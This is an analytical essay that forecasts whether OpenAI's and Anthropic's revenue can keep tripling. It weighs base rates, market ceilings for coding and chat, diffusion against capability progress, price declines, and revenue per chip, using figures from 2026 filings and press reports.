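The results of Chan and colleagues give a rough idea of how much weight the base rate should get. A weight of 14 years matches how often companies with five years of above-median sales growth achieved a sixth, and a weight of 8 years matches how often technology companies did. But tripling is so rare that companies able to do it repeatedly may differ from others much more than companies with above-median growth do. If so, the base rate deserves less weight.

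A forecaster who ignored base rates could use Laplace's rule of succession, which treats tripling and not tripling as equally likely before seeing any data. After three years in which revenue tripled, the rule gives an 80% chance of tripling next year and a 44% chance of tripling five years in a row. The five-year estimate can therefore be either 44% or 0.1%, depending on how relevant the forecaster considers other companies' growth.

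The formula counts 2.9-fold growth as a failure, so a low chance of uninterrupted tripling does not rule out transformative impact. Revenue could grow more slowly and reach the same threshold several years later. The formula also treats the past three years as independent evidence, even though a few products account for much of the growth in all three.

Another year of data would change the estimate only slightly. With a weight of 8 years, another tripling of revenue in 2027 would raise the estimated chance of tripling the following year from 28% to 34%, and a failure to triple would lower it to 26%. A forecaster who is much more confident of continued tripling needs a causal reason to expect AI to differ from earlier products, such as evidence that improving the models keeps enlarging the market for them.

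## Whether more capable models keep enlarging the market

New AI models may enlarge their market because they can often do work that earlier ones could not do at all. Improving Zoom did little to enlarge its market, because it remained a product for video calls. A chatbot competes for what people spend on finding information. A coding agent competes for programmers' wages, and a model that could run a long project by itself would compete for the wages of whole teams. The addressable market is the total spending a product could win with its present abilities. If models improve fast enough, this market expands before sales have filled the old one, and growth need not slow until AI can do nearly all paid work.

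The market has plenty of room to grow. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its filing, values the work of knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate of $130 billion is 0.3% of that, and 0.65% of the $20 trillion wage bill for remote work. But Lorica points out that the value of the work is not the same as the revenue available to companies that sell models.

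### Diffusion and progress

You and Bye distinguish two sources of revenue growth. Diffusion is the spread of abilities that models already have to more users and more uses. Progress is the arrival of new abilities. A simple equation shows why the difference matters:

revenue = W × a × u × p

Here W is the wage bill for remote work, a is the share of that work models can do, u is the share of the doable work customers have given them, and p is AI's price as a fraction of the wage. Diffusion raises u, and progress raises a. Once customers use AI for everything it can do, u is 1 and only progress can add revenue.

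For a rough idea of how far diffusion could go, suppose models can do a fifth of remote work. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate for US wages that is close to this. If AI costs a third of the wage, today's $130 billion in revenue means that customers have handed over about 10% of the work that models could do. Handing over the rest would raise revenue to $1.3 trillion, equivalent to about two years of growth if revenue triples each year.

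You and Bye are more cautious. They think that if the two companies' revenue passes $300 billion in the next year and models then stop improving, AI will still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. That implies diffusion alone could multiply revenue by a little over three. Applied to $130 billion, that ratio gives about $430 billion, or one more year of tripling. Neither estimate reaches the $4 trillion that would mark a large rise in world growth, so any forecast that revenue will reach that level soon depends on models continuing to improve.

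### Forecasting from what AI can already do

Erdil argues that most of AI's future economic gains will come from tasks it cannot yet perform, and that forecasters who start from its present abilities will badly underestimate them. His main example is a 2024 calculation by the economist Daron Acemoglu, which has four steps:

1. Language models can affect tasks that make up about 20% of US wages.
2. Automation is cost-effective for 23% of those tasks, or 4.6% of the total.
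3. AI cuts labor costs on those tasks by about 30%. Labor is about half of their total cost, so the overall saving is 15%.
4. A 15% saving raises productivity on those tasks by about 18%, and 4.6% × 18% is roughly 0.8%.

Acemoglu's own estimate was a 0.7% gain in output over ten years. Erdil considers this reasonable for a technology that only becomes a better version of today's language models. But the calculation holds the share of work that AI can do (*a*) fixed for the whole decade.

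That assumption would have failed in the past. Erdil reproduces a table from a 2016 *Harvard Business Review* article by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, listing what AI could and couldn't do. The table doesn't mention programming, mathematics, reading comprehension or image generation, all of which had become important by 2025. Anyone who used it to estimate AI's market in 2016 would have left out the products that now earn nearly all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue.

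The argument is convincing about direction but gives little information about speed. Erdil reasons that, for most tasks, AI developers already have about as much computing power as the brain uses and as much training data as a person sees in a lifetime, but lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. He assumes that finding one could take anywhere from about 10³⁰ operations, an upper bound on what researchers have already used, to 10⁴⁵, an upper bound on what evolution could have used. He gives each order of magnitude in between the same probability. A thousandfold increase in computation by 2030 would cover three of these roughly 15 orders of magnitude, for a 20% chance of success. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then says the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

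A month after making this argument, Erdil published a median estimate of 20 years until remote work is automated, with revenue growth slowing before then. So even someone who strongly believes new abilities will enlarge the market can still doubt they will arrive fast enough to keep revenue tripling.

### Successive S-curves

In the stacked S-curve model proposed by You and Bye, each major new AI ability starts its own adoption curve, and total revenue is the sum of these curves. Their two examples are ChatGPT and coding agents. OpenAI took in $28 million in 2022, most of it before ChatGPT came out that November. ChatGPT and the more capable GPT-4 then raised OpenAI's revenue to $1 billion a year during 2023, before growth slowed. The coding agent curve began in late 2025, around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

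Suppose that a new market opens every τ years, that each is k times as large as the one before, and that all of them fill at the same speed. Total revenue then multiplies by k every τ years, so the annual growth factor is

g = k^(1/τ).

| Time between new markets | Size of each new market relative to the last, for revenue to triple every year | For revenue to double every year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
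| 1 year | 3 times | 2 times |
| 2 years | 9 times | 4 times |
| 3 years | 27 times | 8 times |

Opus 4.5 came three years after ChatGPT. If breakthroughs of that kind drive revenue and keep arriving every three years, each must open a market 27 times as large as the last for revenue to keep tripling every year. One such breakthrough would take revenue from $130 billion to $3.5 trillion, and a second would take it far past total wages for remote work. Sustained tripling is easier to believe if smaller, more frequent improvements also enlarge the market. Growth in 2024 is some evidence that they do, since revenue tripled that year without a comparable breakthrough, although the continued spread of ChatGPT could also explain it.

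A forecaster can break almost any growth record into S-curves after the fact, so the idea is useful only if someone identifies the next curve in advance. You and Bye offer two candidates: agents that can carry out large projects, and AI that automates white-collar work well beyond coding. They don't estimate when either will arrive or how much revenue it would bring.

Growth in 2026 looks more like a single large S-curve than a rapid series of them. Annualized growth in the combined run rate fell from about elevenfold in the first quarter, just after the release of Opus 4.5, to about 2.4-fold since August. Both companies released several new models in that time. If each of those models had opened a large new market, growth should have slowed less, though seasonal effects may explain some of the slowdown.

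### Revenue by the age of the model

More than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models at most six months old, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). This figure, from the company's filing, seems to link revenue directly to model progress. Azhar, who founded Exponential View, concludes that new models seem to be the key to spurring growth.

The obvious objection is that customers are just switching to the newest model. A subscriber to the Claude app may get the latest model without doing anything, and a programmer can often change models by editing one line of code. If every customer switched immediately and spent the same amount as before, all revenue would come from new models and the market would not grow.

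Fast growth could also produce the figure without any customers switching models. Suppose that all of Anthropic's customers kept spending the same amount on the same old models, and that all additional spending went to new ones. Anthropic recognized $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $17.0 billion in the third, so new models would account for 72% of third-quarter revenue. The same calculation gives 82% for the second quarter, because revenue two quarters earlier was only about $2.0 billion. That $2.0 billion is the 2025 total minus revenue for the first nine months, which Sacra, a technology research firm, puts at $2.5 billion.

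The 80% figure could therefore occur in a market that isn't growing, or in one where nobody switches. It shows that Anthropic could lose revenue quickly if it stopped releasing competitive models, but much of that revenue might go to its rivals.

### Retention and spending per customer

Anthropic's net revenue retention of about 900% is better evidence of a growing market. If customers only moved a fixed budget to newer models, retention would be 100%.

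Few people seem to have expected this. In June, before the filing, PitchBook's analyst note *Anthropic* (2026) estimated retention at 140% to 170%, which would be excellent for an ordinary software company.

Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about 12.3-fold over the year. If the retention figure covers the same period and all of the company's customers, then customers who were already paying a year ago now provide 9 / 12.3, or 73%, of revenue, and new customers provide the other 27%.

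The increase in existing customers' spending could still have three causes:

- Customers found new tasks that earlier models could not do, which is progress.
- More of their employees started using abilities that models already had, which is diffusion.
- They moved spending from other AI companies to Anthropic, which does not enlarge the market.

The third cause cannot explain most of the growth, since OpenAI's revenue also grew rapidly over the same year. Retention figures can't separate the first two, because the accounts look the same whether a company gives a coding agent to ten times as many programmers or gives each programmer's agent ten times as much work.

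Spending per customer doesn't settle the question either. Sacra reports that customers who spent at least $100,000 over twelve months provided $26.1 billion, or 74% of Anthropic's revenue in that period. There were about 11,900 of them, so they spent an average of $2.2 million each. If the roughly 950 such customers a year earlier provided the same share of revenue, they spent $2.0 million to $2.3 million each, so the average hardly changed. This steady average is weak evidence of diffusion, because thousands of companies passed $100,000 for the first time during the year. These smaller newcomers pulled the average down even as older customers spent far more.

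Sacra estimates that Anthropic's top five customers account for about a quarter of its revenue, or close to $1.8 billion each. If some of them resell Claude inside their own products, their higher spending comes partly from new users whom Anthropic doesn't count as customers.

Businesses still spend little per user on AI outside coding. Employers pay an average of less than $75 a month for each Claude Enterprise user who doesn't write code (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). About 60 million Americans have jobs that can be done from home. If all of them used AI at that price, revenue would be about $54 billion a year, less than half of what OpenAI and Anthropic already earn. To bring in trillions of dollars, these users would have to use AI for much more of their work, which probably requires better models.

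### OpenAI's flat autumn

OpenAI's flat run rate in October and November looks like a counterexample, because the release of GPT-6.2 on 17 November brought in no visible new revenue. *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal's sources pointed to weak consumer and business spending as well as the model's poor reception.

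Forlini adds competition as a possible cause. Google's Neon model, released in late November, has been gaining market share, according to data from OpenRouter, a service that connects software to many companies' models. Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, in early December.

None of these events can explain why OpenAI's revenue was already flat in October. GPT-6.2 was on sale for only the last two weeks of the two months, Neon for even less, and Ergo came out after those months ended. More likely, Anthropic won most of the new spending in October, since its run rate rose by $10 billion that month. This fits the view of insiders cited in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) that OpenAI's customers had not increased their spending. If OpenAI's revenue was flat throughout October, the two companies' combined run rate still grew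 8% that month, or about 2.6-fold a year.

The reverse happened in the previous quarter. OpenAI told Forlini that its run rate from business customers had doubled in the third quarter, while Anthropic, whose new models had disappointed customers, grew more slowly. Model quality clearly affects which company customers pay, but this is much weaker evidence that it affects how much they spend in total.

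GPT-6.2 is also an imperfect test of whether greater capability brings more revenue. One early tester Forlini quotes "genuinely hated" parts of the model and preferred Opus 5.5 for coding, but was very impressed by GPT-6.2's ability to operate a computer. That ability could eventually open a market outside coding, and two weeks is too short for businesses to build anything on it. But supporters of the expanding-market argument can't dismiss every disappointing release as insufficiently capable, or no result would count against their argument. They need to measure capability independently of sales and then see whether revenue follows within a year or so.

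### Falling prices

Better models can also reduce revenue by making each task cheaper. Rijo reports that Anthropic states in its filing that Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5. After such a cut, customers must run 1.7 times as many tasks to keep revenue level and five times as many to triple it. If two such cuts came in one year, tripling revenue would require more than eight times as many tasks.

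Prices have not yet held Anthropic back. According to Lorica, the company earned about 40 cents in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 for every dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure, including the cost of training new models. Lower prices probably also helped by making more tasks worth giving to AI.

Over several years, though, falling prices could cancel most of the gain from new abilities. Suppose AI now costs a third of the wage for the work it does, and its price falls by 40% a year. After 4.6 years, the time revenue would take to reach $20 trillion if it kept tripling at a constant rate, AI would cost about 3% of the wage. If customers bought no more remote work than they do now, AI could then do all of it worldwide for about $640 billion a year. For revenue to approach $20 trillion, demand would have to grow enormously, or sellers would have to charge much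 more for the newest and hardest tasks.

### Competition from open-weight models

How much sellers can charge depends partly on how long they stay ahead of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run for little more than the cost of computing. PitchBook estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months and notes that open-weight models from Meta and DeepSeek have been narrowing the gap.

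This makes revenue more sensitive to the speed of progress. Suppose competition pushes prices down to about the cost of computing power once an ability is a year old. If the market triples every year, two-thirds of the work AI can do is work it couldn't do a year earlier, and sellers can still charge a premium for it. If the market grows only 30% a year, that share is less than a quarter. Slower progress would therefore reduce revenue both by opening fewer markets and by exposing a larger share of existing ones to cheap competition.

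PitchBook thinks Anthropic has some protection because customers have built Claude Code into their systems for testing and releasing software and for meeting regulations, which makes it costly to replace. But new spending moved between OpenAI and Anthropic within a few months, which suggests this protection is limited. Anthropic seems to rely more on staying ahead. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI help build better AI, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

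### Slow reorganization and physical work

A model may be able to do a job years before companies are organized to use it. Coding agents were unusually easy to adopt because programmers already kept their work in files that a model could read and had automatic tests to check the results. Handing an insurance company's claims department over to a model would mean changing the company's record systems, its approval rules and who is legally responsible for mistakes. Electric motors took decades to transform factories for similar reasons.

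If this kind of delay makes every new market take two years longer to fill, each revenue level arrives two years later but the growth factor stays the same. Growth slows when each market takes longer to fill than the one before, which seems likely as AI moves from individual programmers' tasks to the work of whole departments.

Physical work also limits the market. The world's wages probably total around $60 trillion, about half of GDP, and remote work accounts for about a third of those wages. Erdil expects AI to match people last at tasks evolution has made them very efficient at, such as perceiving their surroundings and controlling their bodies. On that view, AI could do most scientific reasoning before it could do a plumber's job. Even if models could do every task on a computer and sellers charged full wages for it, revenue would stop at about $20 trillion until robots could do much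 of the remaining work.

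## Whether revenue can spread beyond coding tools and chat subscriptions

OpenAI and Anthropic earn much of their revenue from chat subscriptions and coding tools. Even generous estimates of those two markets fall far short of $10 trillion a year, so any forecast of revenue at that level depends on customers paying for AI to do many other kinds of work.

### Revenue by product and customer

OpenAI earned about half of its third-quarter revenue from businesses and half from consumers. Business revenue doubled from the previous quarter and consumer revenue rose 20%, according to 孙 (2026), in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*. If each half brought in $5 billion, the second-quarter figures would have been $2.5 billion and $4.2 billion. Their sum matches the $6.7 billion that Dina (2026) reports for that quarter in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

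If OpenAI's business and consumer revenue both grew steadily, their run rates at the end of September were about $28 billion and $22 billion. Business revenue would have moved ahead in mid-August, which is when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told investors it had, according to Forlini's *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (2026). OpenAI had not expected the two to be equal until the end of the year, according to 网通社's *OpenAI企业业务收入超预期 成为主要收入来源* (2026).

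Advertising revenue is still small. By the end of August, less than 200 days after they launched, ChatGPT's ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, and OpenAI had signed up 100,000 advertisers by October.

Anthropic earned $26.3 billion, or 79% of its revenue, from metered use in the first nine months of 2026, and $6.9 billion from subscriptions, Sacra reports. GeekPark's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026) puts the first-half figures at $13.1 billion and $3.2 billion. By subtraction, subscriptions made up about 22% of third-quarter revenue, up from 17% in 2025. Some subscriptions are business plans, so individual subscribers account for less than that.

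The table applies Anthropic's third-quarter split to its latest run rate. The division of OpenAI's revenue is an estimate from the growth rates above.

| Source of revenue | Annual rate | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, metered use | $63 billion | 48% |
| Anthropic, individual and business subscriptions | $18 billion | 14% |
| OpenAI, businesses | $28 billion | 21% |
| OpenAI, consumer subscriptions | $21 billion | 16% |
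| OpenAI, advertising | $1 billion | 1% |

Neither company appears to publish the share of its revenue that comes from coding. AI Tool Briefing's *Anthropic's $965B IPO* relays press estimates from the spring that Claude Code brought in 50% to 60% of Anthropic's run rate. These estimates seem too high. Claude Code's run rate was about $2.5 billion in February. Half of Anthropic's $47 billion run rate in late May would be $23.5 billion, so Claude Code would have had to grow more than ninefold in about three months. The estimates may also include revenue from coding tools that other companies have built on Claude.

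Coding is probably still the largest single use. In the interview with Morningstar, Rolfes called Claude Code the biggest driver of Anthropic's growth. If coding provides half of the two companies' combined revenue, it brings in about $65 billion a year.

### Concentration among customers and users

At the end of 2023, about 20 customers paid Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. About 11,900 now pay that much, and they provide 74% of its revenue. The rest comes from about 40 million smaller customers, who pay an average of roughly $230 each.

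Anthropic has become less dependent on its largest customers. According to Sacra, the top five provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 but 21% in the third quarter, which implies about 29% in the first half. So more companies are buying from Anthropic, though they could all be buying coding tools.

Spending varies even more between individual users. GeekPark, citing the filing, reports that Claude Enterprise users without Claude Code spent an average of under $75 a month in the third quarter, while the top 5% of users with it spent about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500 a month. One heavy coding user could therefore bring in more revenue than a department of fifteen office workers without Claude Code.

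GeekPark also points out that Anthropic's 900% net revenue retention excludes individual Pro and Max subscribers. Existing business customers therefore provide somewhat less than the 73% of current revenue that the figure would imply if it covered all customers. If individuals provided at most 17% of revenue a year ago, existing business customers now provide between about 60% and 73%.

### A ceiling for coding

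The most that employers are likely to spend on coding tools depends on how many developers there are, what they earn, and how much of that pay employers would spend on AI instead. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.9 million software developers and testers in 2024, with median pay of about $131,000, so their combined pay is about $250 billion a year.

The research firm SlashData estimated that there were roughly 37 million professional developers worldwide in early 2025. Their average pay is much less certain, but if we assume it is $40,000, they earn about $1.5 trillion in total.

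| AI spending as a share of developers' pay | US revenue | Worldwide revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | $35 billion | $210 billion |
| 30% | $75 billion | $440 billion |
| 100% | $250 billion | $1.5 trillion |

The first row is roughly what employers would spend on AI if they spent as much on every developer's use, relative to US pay, as they now spend on that of Anthropic's heaviest Enterprise users. Even the last row is well below Greenblatt's threshold of $600 billion in US revenue. Reaching that threshold through coding alone would require US employers to spend more than twice as much on AI as they now pay their developers. Worldwide, $10 trillion is almost seven times what all developers earn, and $20 trillion is more than thirteen times.

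Coding revenue could exceed developers' current pay, because employers may want far more software once it becomes cheap. Rolfes gives the example of Vercel, a company that helps developers build websites. In July its token use rose 59% and its spending rose 37%, even though the average price per token fell 13.6%. People who never learned to program may also start commissioning their own software. Still, a sevenfold increase in world spending on software production would be extraordinary, and if coding revenue tripled every year from $65 billion, it would equal all developers' current pay by late 2029.

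### A ceiling for chat

ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom about 8.5%, or about 100 million, pay for a subscription. Of these subscribers, 22 million joined in the third quarter. OpenAI's consumer revenue that quarter, excluding advertising, works out to about $18 a month per subscriber.

The next table raises the number of users to 6 billion, roughly everyone who uses the internet, and then raises the share who pay.

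| Users | Share who pay | Revenue at $18 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 8.5% | $22 billion |
| 1.2 billion | 25% | $65 billion |
| 6 billion | 8.5% | $110 billion |
| 6 billion | 25% | $320 billion |
| 6 billion | 50% | $650 billion |

The price in the last row is optimistic, as is the number of subscribers, since most of the new subscribers would live in countries where $18 a month is a lot of money. Even if every US resident subscribed at that price, revenue would be about $73 billion a year. Subscriptions would bring in $10 trillion a year only if every internet user in the world paid about $140 a month, which is more than a tenth of world GDP per person. For $20 trillion, the price would be about $280.

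Advertising could earn money from people who never subscribe, but the whole world spends only a little over $1 trillion a year on it.

The most generous estimates for coding and chat, plus all the world's advertising spending, total a little over $3 trillion. A more moderate combination of 30% of developers' pay, subscriptions from a quarter of internet users, and a tenth of advertising spending totals about $870 billion. If the two companies' revenue tripled every year, it would pass the moderate total in summer 2028 and the generous one in autumn 2029. Other kinds of work would therefore have to provide much of the growth within about two years.

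### Why coding came first

The automatic tests that make a coding agent's work easy to check also help train the models. An AI company can have a model attempt a programming problem many times, reward the attempts that pass, and repeat this across millions of problems without paying a person to grade the attempts.

The value of easy checking shows up in a simple calculation. Suppose a task takes a person h hours, an AI system gets it right with probability q, and a person needs c hours to check the result. If the check catches every failure and the person then does the failed tasks from scratch, the average time the person spends is

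c + (1 − q) × h.

The table uses a ten-hour task. The half-hour check could be a set of software tests, and the eight-hour check a lawyer rereading every case that a brief cites.

| AI success rate | Person's time with a half-hour check | Person's time with an eight-hour check |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.5 hours | 10 hours |
| 95% | 1 hour | 8.5 hours |
| 99% | 0.6 hours | 8.1 hours |

At an 80% success rate, AI saves the programmer three-quarters of their time but saves the lawyer none. Raising the rate to 99% barely helps the lawyer as long as someone still has to reread everything. AI saves much time in work like the lawyer's only once customers trust it enough to check its work less.

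Coding has other advantages. Public repositories supplied enormous amounts of code for training, and developers adopt new tools with little persuasion. GeekPark's account of the filing describes developers trying Claude themselves and then pressing their employers to buy it, which has let Anthropic grow with a smaller sales force than other large business software companies.

Selling to other professions seems to take more effort. Anthropic has committed an initial $100 million to a network of partners for training, technical support and marketing, and it relies on consulting firms to adapt Claude to particular industries. One of them, Deloitte, has made Claude available to more than 470,000 of its own employees. If each employee brought in today's average of $75 a month, even this very large deployment would produce only about $420 million a year, or 0.5% of Anthropic's run rate. The actual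 price is not public.

### Signs of spread in usage

The best evidence that AI is spreading to other work is how people use it. In January 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that can read files, operate applications and carry out multi-step tasks. According to Rijo, Anthropic states in its filing that customers adopted Cowork faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same point after its release.

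That comparison is weaker than it seems. Anthropic's run rate was about nine times as high at the start of 2026 as at the start of 2025, so it had many more existing customers when it launched Cowork. Faster adoption also doesn't necessarily mean higher spending.

People use Cowork mostly for work other than writing software. The Decoder, citing Anthropic's data, reports that software development accounts for 8.7% of its use and running software systems for another 7%. Research takes up 6.4%, data analysis 5.8% and sales operations 4%. The largest uses are routine office jobs such as gathering scattered figures into a spreadsheet, preparing slides and writing checklists for new employees.

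Claude Code is also spreading into other work. Anthropic found that over seven months, the share of sessions spent debugging fell by nearly half, while people used it more to run and deploy code, analyze data and write documents. Using freelance job postings to estimate what each task was worth, Anthropic found that the typical task became about 25% more valuable. At that pace, value per task would rise by nearly half in a year. Anthropic's revenue grew ninefold in ten months, so more valuable tasks account for only a small part of the increase.

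Earlier data, however, suggest that Anthropic's revenue was becoming more dependent on coding. According to the company, people used the Claude app for more varied work between November 2025 and February 2026, but coding's share of metered traffic grew. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from metered use.

### Law, finance, medicine and science

Evidence about spending in particular professions is mostly anecdotal. Sacra reports that Spellbook, a contract-review company that bought much of its AI from Anthropic, moved much of that spending to OpenAI after Anthropic began selling its own legal product, Claude for Legal. Lawyers are paying for AI, but companies like Spellbook keep part of the money, so AI revenue from legal work can grow faster than the portion that reaches OpenAI or Anthropic.

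The accounting firm PwC reportedly used Claude to shorten an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. A saving that large could support much higher prices for AI. However, much of the ten weeks may have been waiting time, so the shorter process does not show how many hours of paid work AI replaced.

Medicine involves a lot of paperwork, such as asking insurers to approve a treatment or appealing a refused claim. Someone can eventually check the result of these tasks, because the insurer either pays or doesn't. Sacra describes them as an opportunity but gives no revenue for them.

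Scientific research may bring in little revenue even when the work is valuable. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 950 Claude agents had searched biological datasets for 21 hours and helped identify an enzyme system whose function researchers are still investigating. The search used 210 million tokens, which would cost at most $10,500 at the highest price Sacra lists, $50 per million output tokens for the Fable 5.1 model. At that price, Anthropic would have to sell nearly 100,000 such searches a year to bring in $1 billion. It does not yet report significant revenue from scientific research.

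OpenAI's executives see broader demand. *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that Friar credited the doubling of business revenue to coding, cybersecurity and the company's Dots assistants. Friar also said, according to the article, that sales to small and medium-sized businesses grew more in the third quarter than in the previous six quarters combined. But coding and cybersecurity are both software work. Forlini notes that software engineers have been moving to OpenAI because of its price cuts, so some of the business growth probably came from Anthropic's coding customers.

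### Checkable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on tasks with verifiable results and how well it performs on open-ended ones. They expect AI to improve quickly and to transform the economy, but think that how fast people and organizations change will determine how fast its effects arrive. If they are right, coding is a poor guide to how quickly AI revenue will grow in management, law or teaching, where people often disagree about what a good result is.

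People who expect broader growth could reply that employers already spend trillions of dollars on work they cannot fully check. A company rarely redoes its lawyers' research or its consultants' analysis. It relies on their reputation and its ability to sue them for negligence. AI companies could earn similar trust by building a record of reliable work or accepting liability for mistakes. Buyers can also check some open-ended work indirectly. For example, a company that uses AI for customer service can count how many customers call back with the same problem.

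The evidence so far fits both views. Use is spreading to office work, as the broader view predicts, but office workers still spend very little on AI, which fits the view that open-ended tasks are harder to automate. Low spending could also be temporary, since Cowork is less than a year old. Anthropic has not published Cowork's revenue.

Revenue growth may also depend on whether customers keep tolerating the costs. The consulting firm Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies that had invested in AI and concluded that "the value didn't arrive," according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Combined revenue has more than doubled since the end of March, so this disappointment has not yet reduced total spending. But customers could cut back quickly, because many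 of Anthropic's contracts let them reduce their use with little or no notice, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion in contracted future revenue, only about two months of sales at its current run rate.

### Figures to watch

Enterprise users who don't use Claude Code spend an average of $75 a month, which is the most useful figure here. The roughly 60 million Americans who could work from home would each have to use about $830 of AI a month to bring in $600 billion a year. That is eleven times the current average, but only a little over half of what Anthropic's heaviest coding users spend. If the average tripled every year, it would pass $830 in late 2028, though nearly all of those 60 million people would also have to be paying users by then for revenue to reach $600 billion.

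Separate revenue figures for Cowork, Dots and other agents would help show whether rising use outside coding is turning into sales. More customers paying $100,000 or more would be better evidence if Anthropic also reported their industries, because a bank and a software company can both spend that much on coding.

Net revenue retention would be more informative if Anthropic reported it separately for coding and other work. High retention among insurers or law firms that had already used AI for a year would suggest they had found lasting uses for it. But a surge of new customers could come from companies running trials they later abandon.

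## The computing power and investment that further growth needs

Whatever work customers buy from an AI company, its models need chips to do it. An identity, an equation that is true by definition, therefore links revenue to computing power:

revenue = C × s × v

Here C is the company's total computing power, s is the share it uses to serve customers instead of developing new models, and v is the revenue it earns per unit of that share. Revenue's growth factor is the product of the growth factors of C, s and v, so revenue can't grow unless at least one of them does.

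For example, Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity companies add each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If a company's computing power grows at the same rate and its revenue triples each year, s × v has to grow by a factor of 3 / 2.5 = 1.2 a year, which roughly doubles it over four years. If revenue grows tenfold a year, s × v has to quadruple every year.

The share s can't exceed 100%, so raising it can support growth only for a limited time. After that, a company needs more chips or more revenue from each chip to keep growing.

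### Revenue per chip

Analysts often measure computing power in H100-equivalents. The H100 was the most common AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and a Google chip that performs 2.3 times as many operations per second counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents (Epoch AI, *AI chip sales*).

In April 2025, Erdil divided the AI industry's revenue by the world's stock of data center chips and got about $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent, roughly what the average person in the world produces. This figure had not risen since ChatGPT's release, although the models had improved greatly. Erdil saw no reason to expect a large increase until AI had automated much of the economy.

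Newer data allow a similar calculation for OpenAI and Anthropic. The chip figures for 2023 to 2025 come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). For late 2026, the table assumes that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled again, as Epoch AI thought likely. For Anthropic, it assumes 5 gigawatts of data center capacity, a figure that Parekh (2026), in *AI*, takes from The Information, and a third more computing power per gigawatt than a year earlier.

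| Date | Company | H100-equivalents | Run-rate revenue | Revenue per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | OpenAI | 0.1 million | $2 billion | $20,000 |
| End of 2024 | OpenAI | 0.4 million | $5.5 billion | $14,000 |
| End of 2025 | OpenAI | 1.7 million | $21 billion | $12,000 |
| End of 2025 | Anthropic | 1 million | $9 billion | $9,000 |
| End of 2025 | Both | 2.7 million | $30 billion | $11,000 |
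| Late 2026 | OpenAI | 6.8 million | $50 billion | $7,000 |
| Late 2026 | Anthropic | 4.8 million | $81 billion | $17,000 |
| Late 2026 | Both | 11.6 million | $131 billion | $11,000 |

Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue per chip hardly changed in 2026 and is still close to Erdil's figure, although Anthropic's nearly doubled and OpenAI's fell. The late-2026 rows are rough estimates. If both companies have a fifth fewer chips than the table assumes, their combined revenue per chip is $14,000.

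Peak operations per second may also be the wrong measure for agents, which need a lot of memory and fast communication between chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* uses an index that accounts for both and finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If that growth continued, revenue could triple in a year even if each unit of agent capacity earned a third less.

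### Anthropic's first quarter of 2026

In early 2026, Kokotajlo replied to Larsen's extrapolation of tenfold annual revenue growth at Anthropic by pointing to limits on computing power. He argued that Anthropic would already have to earn more per unit of computing power to grow tenfold in 2026. It would then have to roughly triple its revenue per unit in 2027 and again in 2028, because its computing power would only triple each year. He thought much of its earlier growth had come from shifting computing power from research to customers, which can't continue indefinitely.

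Anthropic's run rate then rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter. If its computing power was growing fourfold a year, it grew only about 1.4-fold in those three months, so s × v must have risen about 2.4-fold. Kokotajlo said he was surprised but stood by his comment. His arithmetic was right, since Anthropic needed much more revenue per unit of computing power, but the company managed to get it.

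Anthropic's filing shows where the increase came from. Kahn reports that the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it was a year earlier, while the cost of serving customers rose only 135%, to $2.4 billion. The next table breaks down this growth in dollars, on the assumption that total spending on computing quadrupled, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's long-run trend.

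| Factor | Growth from first half of 2025 to first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Total spending on computing | 4 times |
| Share spent on serving customers | 0.6 times |
| Revenue per dollar spent on serving customers | 6 times |
| Revenue | 14 times |

On these figures, the share of computing that served customers fell, so a change in that share can't explain the year's growth. Revenue per dollar of serving cost rose from about $1.10 to $6.80. Repeating that increase would be difficult, especially if competitors cut prices. Revenue per dollar of all computing has already fallen, from $2.08 in the second quarter to about $1.70 in the third, when Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure.

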